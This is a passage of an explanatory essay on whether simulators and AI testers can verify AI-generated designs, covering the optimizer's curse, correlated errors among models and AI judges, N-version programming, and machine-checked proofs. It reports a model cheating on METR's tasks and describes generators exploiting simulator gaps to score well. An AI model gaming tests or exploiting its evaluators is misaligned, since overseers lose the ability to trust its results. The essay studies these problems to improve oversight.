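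Small errors also accumulate, because a world model bases each prediction on its earlier ones. Davies and colleagues ran PrimeSim for one to almost two minutes at a time. Even with the best memory design they tried, the squared error in the images roughly quadrupled between the first three seconds and the last three. An insulin simulator run over six months has a similar problem if each day's result affects the next.

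Unfamiliar scenes also made PrimeSim less accurate. On recordings with a familiar robot but new clothes, rooms and camera positions, its squared error was about 2.5 times as large as on familiar material. The simulated arms still followed their commands, but the cloth drifted from its correct position once the robot was handling it closely. Davies and colleagues report that training on 200 more short clips removed most of the difference. That is encouraging for developers who can collect clips of the new situation, but less so for those who must test a new design before building it.

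### Why the best score is usually too high

Simulator errors do more harm when a generator proposes the designs, because developers use the one with the highest score. A design can score high because it is good or because an error happens to raise its score, and the top-scoring design usually benefits from both.

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 designs whose true quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. The simulator's score for each design is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a spread of e. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. It follows that:

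winner's average score = 3.24 × √(1 + e²)

winner's average true quality = 3.24 / √(1 + e²)

| Spread of the simulator's error, e | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The simulator's errors in this example average zero over all 1,000 designs, so an ordinary validation study would show no bias. The exaggeration comes entirely from choosing the design with the best simulated result, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

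Searching more designs increases the exaggeration. With a million designs and e = 1, the winner scores about 6.9, but its true value is about 3.4. The developers get a better design than they would from 1,000, but they overestimate it by 3.4 instead of 2.3. A bigger search is therefore still useful for discovery, but the winner's score becomes more misleading for assurance as the generator gets faster.

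The example so far assumes that the simulator is equally reliable for every design, which is unlikely if some are much more unusual than others. Suppose that 990 of the designs are familiar, with an error spread of 0.5, and ten are so unusual that their error spread is 5. All 1,000 have the same range of true quality. One of the ten unusual designs will get the top score more than nine times in ten. When that happens, its score averages about 8 but its true quality averages about 0.3, hardly better than a design picked at random. The best-scoring familiar design would have had a true quality of 2.9.

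The main reason to worry about unfamiliar designs is that a search keeps the designs the simulator overrates and discards the ones it underrates. If the simulator makes larger errors in both directions on unfamiliar designs, the search will favor them even if the simulator isn't biased toward novelty.

### Designs that exploit the test

The designs in those examples don't adapt to the simulator. A generator that trains on the simulator's scores can do more than select designs that score well by luck, because training changes its designs in whatever way raises the score, even if the score rises only because of a mistake in the simulator. Suppose every virtual patient eats breakfast at exactly 7:00. A controller could learn to deliver insulin at 6:45 each morning and get excellent results. It could then cause dangerously low glucose the first day a real patient slept late. Nobody would have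 intended this, and the controller's code might not mention breakfast.

Volkswagen did something similar on purpose. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized an official emissions test. The clues included the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

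The laboratory measured the exhaust accurately, but its results predicted emissions on the road poorly because the cars ran differently when nobody was testing them. Better laboratory instruments wouldn't have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

AI models can also find ways to pass a test without doing what it is meant to measure. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either number a robust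 measurement. How cheating was scored changed the result about 25-fold, far more than the errors in most of the robot studies.

METR could produce the lower estimate only because it had noticed the cheating. An exploit that looks like good work is harder to catch. In an insulin simulator, it might look like unusually steady glucose levels.

Training a policy against a simulator doesn't always lead it to exploit the simulator. Davies and colleagues trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps, using only PrimeSim's own judgments of whether the policy had succeeded. The success rate rose from 60.1% to 71.9% by PrimeSim's estimate and from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO, so almost all of the improvement was real, at least as LIBERO measures it. The researchers deliberately kept the training short, so the result shows that moderate optimization can be safe, but not how much more developers can do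 before the two success rates diverge.

### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest precaution is to stay close to designs with known results. In the example with ten unusual designs, excluding those ten raises the average quality of the winner from below 0.5 to about 2.9. One way to do this is to limit what the generator may change, but that also rules out some of the best designs.

Deciding whether a new design is close enough to earlier ones is difficult when designs have many features. Suppose developers call a feature familiar if it falls within the range that covers 95% of earlier designs, and suppose the features vary independently. A new design from the same source would then have only a 36% chance of being familiar in every feature if it had 20 features, and less than a 1% chance if it had 100. A rule requiring every feature to be familiar would reject almost all designs with 100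 features, so somebody has to judge which features matter.

Uncertainty estimates are more flexible, because they let developers consider an unusual design while trusting its score less. In the example, the right adjustment divides each score by 1 + e². The best familiar design falls from 3.6 to 2.9 and the unusual one from about 8 to 0.3, so the developers choose correctly. But they need to know that e, the error spread, is 5 for unusual designs, and they have little data on such designs.

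One common way to estimate a world model's uncertainty is to train several copies from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Wide disagreement is a good reason for caution, but agreement is weaker evidence because copies trained on the same recordings may all lack the same mechanism. The designers of Castle Bravo knew their prediction was uncertain, and accounts usually give their range as 4 to 8 million tons. The actual result was almost twice the top of that range because the range left out the same reaction as the prediction.

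Developers can also run real tests on several of the best-scoring designs and retrain the simulator on the errors they find. With 1,000 designs and e = 1, the top scorer has a true quality of about 2.3. If developers accurately test the ten highest scorers and keep the best, its true quality will be about 3.0, close to the 3.2 that a perfect simulator would achieve. The ten designs would average about 3.8 in score and 1.9 in true quality. Developers would then know that the simulator's top scores are about twice as high as they should be, and could adjust the next batch's scores if its designs are similar.

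Developers have to keep retraining the simulator for as long as the generator is running. Once they fix the breakfast mistake, the next search may find a mistake in how the simulator handles sleep. Failures are also the hardest results to collect. *BWM* points out that robot failures are difficult to gather safely in large numbers, and with insulin controllers, a failure that is useful for retraining may involve a patient losing consciousness.

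Adjusting the design to suit the simulator can also help. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* describes briefly training each policy on examples from REALM before testing it there, so that unfamiliar graphics wouldn't count against it. The average rank correlation with real robots rose from 0.70 to 0.875. The paper warns that too much of this training can make policies repeat fixed movements, which hides how they would cope with anything new. The extra training also makes the tested policy slightly different from the one developers started with.

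Developers could also use several simulators. All three simulators in the same study covered changes in appearance, layout and wording. For these changes, averaging the three rankings gives a mean rank correlation with reality of about 0.70, compared with about 0.57 for a simulator picked at random. The combined ranking did no better than REALM, the best of the three, but developers wouldn't have known in advance which one was best. With only five policies, this evidence is suggestive at most.

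Using several simulators helps more when they make different mistakes. Averaging four simulators with independent errors, each with a spread of 1, cuts the error's spread to 0.5 and raises the winning design's true quality from 2.3 to 2.9. If half of the variance in each simulator's error comes from something they all get wrong, the winning design's quality rises only to about 2.5 with four simulators and can't exceed 2.6 with any number of them. Simulators often share mistakes because their builders rely on the same textbooks, data and software, and the generator may have learned from those sources too.

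## Whether the designer and the tester make the same mistakes

Suppose 5% of the insulin controllers a generator designs have a dangerous flaw, and a simulator misses 10% of flaws. Then 0.5% of all the controllers are flawed but pass. If the simulator misses 60% of the flaws this generator makes, 3% are flawed but pass.

The same simulator could have a higher miss rate for flaws the generator introduces than for flaws people plant. Developers often evaluate a simulator by planting flaws and counting how many it catches. But people plant flaws they already know about, and the simulator's builders probably knew about them too. The flaws the generator introduces may involve something the simulator leaves out.

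A second tester helps only if it catches flaws that the first one missed. If it misses 10% of those flaws, the share of controllers that are flawed but pass falls from 3% to 0.3%. If it misses 90%, the share falls only to 2.7%, though the developers can now report that every controller passed two tests.

Finding out which of these is true takes a lot of physical testing. If 5% of controllers are flawed, developers would have to test about 1,000 randomly chosen ones to find 50 with flaws. If the simulator had passed 30 of those 50, its miss rate could still be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. It's much easier to assume that a tester built separately from the generator will make separate mistakes.

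### Why working separately isn't enough

Software engineers made this assumption in N-version programming, a method for safety-critical systems. Several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should very rarely be wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written separately don't generally fail independently. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users supply gives:

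P(both fail) = p² + σ²

Here p is the average failure rate, and σ² is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. If two such programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability p². Because a variance can't be negative, they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose the average program fails on 1% of inputs, and all the failures occur on the hardest 2%, each of which causes half of all programs to fail. Two programs chosen at random then fail together on 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, of inputs, which is fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

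Voting doesn't help in this example. At least two of the three programs fail on half of the hard inputs, so the majority is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the same as a single program. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, a vote among three would do slightly worse than one program, failing on 1.3% of all inputs instead of 1.2%.

The formula assumes that both programmers come from the same group. If the designer and the tester come from different groups, the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two groups find the same inputs hard. A covariance can be zero or negative. If the designer fails only on one 2% of inputs and the tester fails only on a separate 2%, they never fail together. So developers should look for a tester that has trouble with different inputs than the designer does, and using separate teams doesn't guarantee this.

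### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

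Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed on almost all the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one case. Developers using the Irvine program to check the Virginia one could have noticed these failures only where the two gave different wrong answers. Checking against any of the six programs that never failed would have revealed all 323 failures, but without the trusted program nobody would have known which six those were.

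About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one part of the task, programmers had to use the angle at one of three points to determine whether the points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry rather than the instructions, which had already been used by other researchers and corrected.

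They also suggest that shared faults might be the most likely to survive debugging, because compilers and ordinary tests catch the careless slips that differ from person to person. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs with faults that are more alike. This could happen with AI too. If a generator revises each controller until it passes its tests in the simulator, most of the remaining flaws will be ones the simulator can't detect.

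Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the original paper concludes only that the method may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that using several versions is useless. The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of experience outside their degrees.

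For very safe systems, testing can't establish independence either. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument for aircraft and similar uses. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 30 billion hours without a joint failure, or more than three million years.

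### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original instructions to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 preliminary cases. More than half of those programs made no mistakes on the million test cases.

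The other programs often failed together. In 429 cases, two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 cases expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages made less difference than one might hope. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

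The most common mistake was again about geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to cover them.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 cases and the average group of three on 131. The share that never failed was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for using several AI-written versions. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one unusually bad program, which failed on 10,469 cases. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

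### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes across more than 350 models. Using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
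|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture agreed about 8 points more often. These effects are small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so most of the agreement also exists between models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models' wrong answers matched about 13 points more often when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

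Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two unrelated models may both choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer to the same question. Mistakes in the answer key are another problem, because the best models will give the right answer and be counted as making the same error.

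Two models may make the same mistake because of shared training or because the wrong answer is tempting, but the difference matters little to a developer choosing a second tester, since the tester approves the mistake either way. Kim and colleagues show this by using each model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever they matched its own.

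Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA that corrects for accuracy. Very accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A score of 0 means they agree only as much as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

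Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The higher scores were partly deserved, since models similar to a good judge are often good themselves. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

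Using a different kind of AI as the judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The judges marked essays, chatbot replies and other material that people had already marked, for a total of 5,003 judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at the errors each decision model had made most confidently:

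| Decision model | Errors repeated by language-model judges | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

If a second tester for insulin controllers repeated the first tester's mistakes at these rates, the share of controllers that are flawed but pass would fall only from 3% to 2.9% or 2.6%. At the rates expected if the testers' mistakes were independent, it would fall to about 1.5%.

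These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the human marks are uncertain. On one set of essays, a person's mark matched the average of the other markers' marks only 51% of the time. When all the AI judges disagree with a human mark, the human mark may be wrong. The Decider is also more similar to its rivals than it seems, because its developers built it from a language model.

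### Whether better models are becoming more alike

Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, which agrees with the accuracy effect Kim and colleagues found. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, models this pattern by assuming that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones.

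Even if models' errors become more alike as the models improve, better models could still let fewer flaws through. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and both are wrong on 5%. Progress then removes four fifths of the errors each makes alone but only a fifth of the shared ones. Each model is now wrong on 5% of questions, and the proportion of its errors that the other shares has risen from 50% to 80%. Yet the share of questions that both get wrong has fallen from 5% to 4%. People may see the error rate halve and wrongly assume that joint failures have fallen at least as fast.

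Newer evidence shows that recent models still share many mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 of 330 competition math problems (5.2%), every model was wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only a little over 2% of problems. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and errors in the answer key could account for some of the 17.

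*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because an election upset makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, asking all three models is clearly much less useful than asking three people who disagree for different reasons.

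Evidence from programming suggests the opposite about capability. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. Weaker models tended to make the same simple errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, while stronger models avoided them. The study didn't include the largest models available, and programming problems have clearer right answers than many exam questions.

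Recent models still share errors, but whether those errors keep increasing with capability seems to depend on the task. Developers can't tell whether a newer model is a more or less independent tester without measuring it on their own problem.

### Simulators and tests that repeat the generator's mistakes

A generator that learns from a simulator may not learn to handle what the simulator leaves out. For example, the diabetes simulator's virtual patients never exercise, so if a generator trained only on them, nothing in its training would lead it to design controllers that reduce insulin before a run. All its controllers might share that flaw, and the simulator would never detect it, even if it caught nearly every other kind. This can happen even if the generator never searches for weaknesses in the simulator's scoring.

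Training the generator on real patients' records could help, because the records would include people who exercise. The generator might still make mistakes, but they would have less to do with the simulator's gaps. A robot policy and a world model can also share gaps if developers train them on the same recordings. If those recordings include no wet floors, the policy may make the robot walk onto one too fast, and the world model may show the robot crossing safely.

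AI-written tests can repeat the mistakes in AI-written code. Suppose an insulin pump's instructions forbid giving more than 4 units in an hour. The model that writes the controller takes this to mean each hour on the clock, so the controller can give 4 units at 9:55 and another 4 at 10:05. If the same model writes the tests, they may also add up the doses for each clock hour, and then running more of them would not reveal the error.

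A software test consists of an input and the result the program should give. A misreading matters most when it makes the expected result wrong, because the test then fails correct programs and passes wrong ones. To avoid this in their own tests, Nogueira and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write the inputs but took the expected results from programs written by people. They also did not include GPT-5-mini among the twelve models they compared.

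An AI can still leave out the inputs that would reveal a problem, such as one dose just before ten o'clock and another just after. Nogueira and colleagues checked for gaps by making small deliberate changes to correct programs and counting how many the tests detected. The tests detected 86% on average. That is good evidence that they were thorough, but these flaws were planted, and the share missed could be quite different for flaws a generator makes itself.

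Comparing programs only by which tests they fail can also hide shared mistakes. For one problem about connected areas on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures. When the researchers read the code, they found that most of the programs made the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

### Which differences help most

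Nogueira and colleagues measured how much developers gain by varying the model, the programming language or the prompt. They combined three programs by majority vote and calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent failures really appeared:

| What the developers vary | Share of the gain when it is the same | Share of the gain when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |
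| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, but still missed more than half of the possible gain. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% with three programs and 69% with five, so choosing the right partner helped more than just choosing a different one. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, because the weaker models could also outvote it when it was right.

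Buying models from different companies made a smaller difference in Chen's data. On a mixture of tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a company's models and 0.46 between companies. If two testers each miss a share m of flaws and their misses have a correlation of r, they both miss a share equal to:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose each tester misses 10% of flaws and these correlations apply. Two testers from the same company would then both miss 5.8% of flaws, compared with 5.1% for two from different companies and 1% for two whose errors were independent. Changing suppliers is easy and worth doing, but here it provides only about a seventh of the improvement that fully independent errors would.

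Adding more models also has a limit. If any tester's objection is enough to reject a design, a flaw gets through only when every tester misses it. Chen proves that developers can't work out how often that happens from data on pairs of testers alone. Suppose three testers each miss half of all flaws, and any two of them miss a quarter in common. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no flaw that all three miss. Developers therefore have to count the flaws that every tester misses, and Chen's result for math problems suggests that there may be about twice as many as the data on pairs would predict.

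A larger panel also rejects more good designs if one objection is enough to reject a design. If ten testers each wrongly reject 5% of good controllers, and their mistakes are independent, the panel rejects about 40% of good controllers. Requiring a majority to object would avoid most of those rejections but let more flaws through. *Three Ceilings* cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which combining several AI judges reduced their preference for their own work but did not eliminate it.

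Another option is to use a cheap tester for easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a more expensive tester. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with their decision models and language models. It saved money, but even with the best possible cutoff it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive language models didn't solve the problem, because they repeated the same errors.

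Giving the tester different information is more promising, because two models with the same gap in their knowledge can't correct each other by reasoning longer. For the pump, a tester could use glucose records from people who had exercised, if the developers kept those records out of the generator's training data. Using the records later to train the next generator might improve how it handles running, but the tester would lose some of its independence, and the developers would need new records to test that generator.

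Fixed physical rules can also catch errors that AI testers share. A simple program could add up the insulin delivered in every 60-minute period, regardless of when it starts, and reject the controller that gave 8 units in ten minutes. Another rule could reject any simulation in which insulin disappears from the body without being broken down or excreted. Suppose such rules catch a third of the flaws that the first tester missed. The share of controllers that are flawed but pass would fall from 3% to 2%, compared with 2.7% for the similar second tester.

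Such rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, and the person who writes them may have misread the instructions too. An engineer who also thinks in clock hours would write a rule that approves the dangerous doses. A glucose simulator would be more likely to catch this mistake, because it doesn't need to interpret the instructions. It would give both doses to a virtual patient and show her glucose falling.

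A physical trial isn't limited by equations missing from the simulator, but its planners can still repeat a mistake. If they ask participants not to exercise because exercise makes the results harder to compare, the trial won't reveal that the controller gives too much insulin before a run. They could check for this by asking a few participants to run under supervision, with glucose tablets ready.

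## Whether AI can check AI without arguing in a circle

A hospital that relies on an AI evaluator's approval of an insulin controller needs some reason to trust the evaluator. If a second AI model graded the evaluator's past decisions and found them good, the hospital would need a reason to trust the second model, and the same would be true of a third. Philosophers call this a regress. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that "infinite monitoring chains" are inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and people don't want to take the experts on trust.

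### How a chain of checks can end

In practice, a chain of checks either ends somewhere or becomes circular, and it becomes circular when every tester comes from the same models and data. Suppose an evaluator has judged 1,000 controllers and was wrong about 100 of them. A second model with much the same training grades those judgments. It catches 20 of the errors but repeats the other 80, so its grades put the evaluator's accuracy at 98% when the true figure is 90%. A third model with the same training would probably give the second a high grade too, and none of these grades would depend on what happened to a patient.

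Ordinary calibration also checks one instrument against another, but it isn't circular. A patient can check her glucose sensor with a fingertip blood test. The maker of the fingertip meter checked it against a laboratory analyzer, and the laboratory checks the analyzer with solutions containing a known weight of pure glucose. Weighing glucose doesn't require a glucose sensor, so the chain of checks ends in a measurement that doesn't depend on the instruments being checked.

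A small sample of real outcomes can serve as the anchor. If developers learned the real outcomes for 100 of the 1,000 controllers, chosen at random, they would expect to find about ten errors by the evaluator. Finding ten would put its error rate between about 5% and 18%. This range is wide, but it rules out the second model's estimate of 2%. Collecting more grades from the second model would not show that its estimate was too low.

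AI models can therefore do most of the checking without making the chain circular, as long as a result from outside the chain could have shown that the models were wrong.

### Older versions of the problem

In the 1980s the sociologist Harry Collins described the same difficulty in physics and called it the experimenter's regress. The physicist Joseph Weber had announced in 1969 that his large aluminum bars were detecting gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, they had to know which detectors worked. But a working detector is one that finds waves when waves are there, so they also had to know whether any waves were reaching the detectors.

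Weber's critics fed artificial pulses of known size into the detectors and found that their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than his. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape. Collins thought such a test couldn't settle the dispute by itself, because it assumes that the pulses resemble the waves. The philosopher Allan Franklin thought the test, together with other evidence, gave physicists good reasons to reject Weber's result.

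Philosophers including Axel Gelfert have discussed a version of this circularity in simulation. Developers judge a simulator partly by whether its results look right, but without measurements to compare against, their idea of what looks right may come from earlier simulators.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued more broadly in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can prove a model of the earth, such as one that predicts groundwater flow, to be true. A mathematical proof works in a closed system, with every premise stated, but natural systems are open, so some of what affects them is always unknown. A model may match the data because two of its errors cancel out, and a different model may match equally well. Observations can therefore support a model to varying degrees, but they can't prove it true.

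This argument rules out certainty, but not calibration. Doctors can use an imperfect model of the body as long as its errors are small enough for the question they are asking, which is what the FDA's idea of a context of use requires.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics is the closed system that Oreskes and her co-authors had in mind, and it has the clearest independent check. Lean is a proof assistant in which a small program checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results for which one AI model found the arguments and then wrote the Lean versions. This isn't circular, because Lean would have rejected any faulty step that the model repeated in the Lean version.

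Only some of the results in OpenAI's much larger release on October 6, 2026, had this kind of check. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

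OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

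In the same article, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says he expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, and OpenAI warns that some of these may be wrong. Readers have to rely on experts or another AI to check them. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one mathematician asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about a prominent result and got the answer that it was "a serious hallucination". Without a record of how often GPT-5.6 Sol is right about research-level proofs, that answer is weak evidence either way.

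Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions someone typed in, so a person still has to check that those definitions express the intended problem. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they did, the proof Lean checked is not the one mathematicians have been reading.

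A similar mismatch would be more dangerous in the insulin pump. If a developer wrote the hourly dose limit in Lean as a limit on each clock hour, an AI could validly prove that a controller obeys it, yet the controller could still give twice the limit within minutes by dosing just before and just after the hour changes.

A valid proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

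### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from mathematics to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems should provide:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
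- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The proposal addresses a weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof can cover every input, including ones nobody thought to try. For the pump, the world model would be something like the diabetes simulator, and the specification might be that glucose never falls below 54 mg/dL. The verifier would have to prove this for every allowed combination of meals and starting conditions, rather than for 300 virtual patients.

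But the proof would hold only relative to the world model. If the model leaves out exercise, the proof covers a patient who never exercises. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and rank world models by how much safety each kind could support. A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. They add that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

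They have several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in reality with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee for a day is 75%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 29,000. By the rule of three, showing that the model is this accurate would take about 300 days of patient data on which it makes no errors. A 99% guarantee for six months would take about 150 years of such data. These figures are pessimistic, since many model errors would harm nobody. But ε has to come from measurements of real patients, so the proof still depends on physical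 testing.

Another reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a good enough world model must be possible. This is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside an AI, in a form that people can't check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to model human behavior in a way that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving the world model a range of possible behaviors and requiring safety for all of them. An insulin pump would then have to be safe whether the patient eats at seven, at ten or not at all, so its controller couldn't exploit a fixed breakfast time. But if the range also includes a patient who skips meals and runs a marathon without warning, almost any useful dose may fail the safety requirement.

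Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. Reviewers can then question them, as a reviewer of Castle Bravo might have questioned a written assumption about lithium-7. This helps less with a cause that nobody has thought of, because the model contains nothing about it for a reviewer to question.

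### Tests that the generator hasn't seen

For most physical designs, the nearest equivalent to Lean is a set of measurements that developers withhold from both the generator and the tester. A simulator that predicts those measurements well can't have done so by memorizing them.

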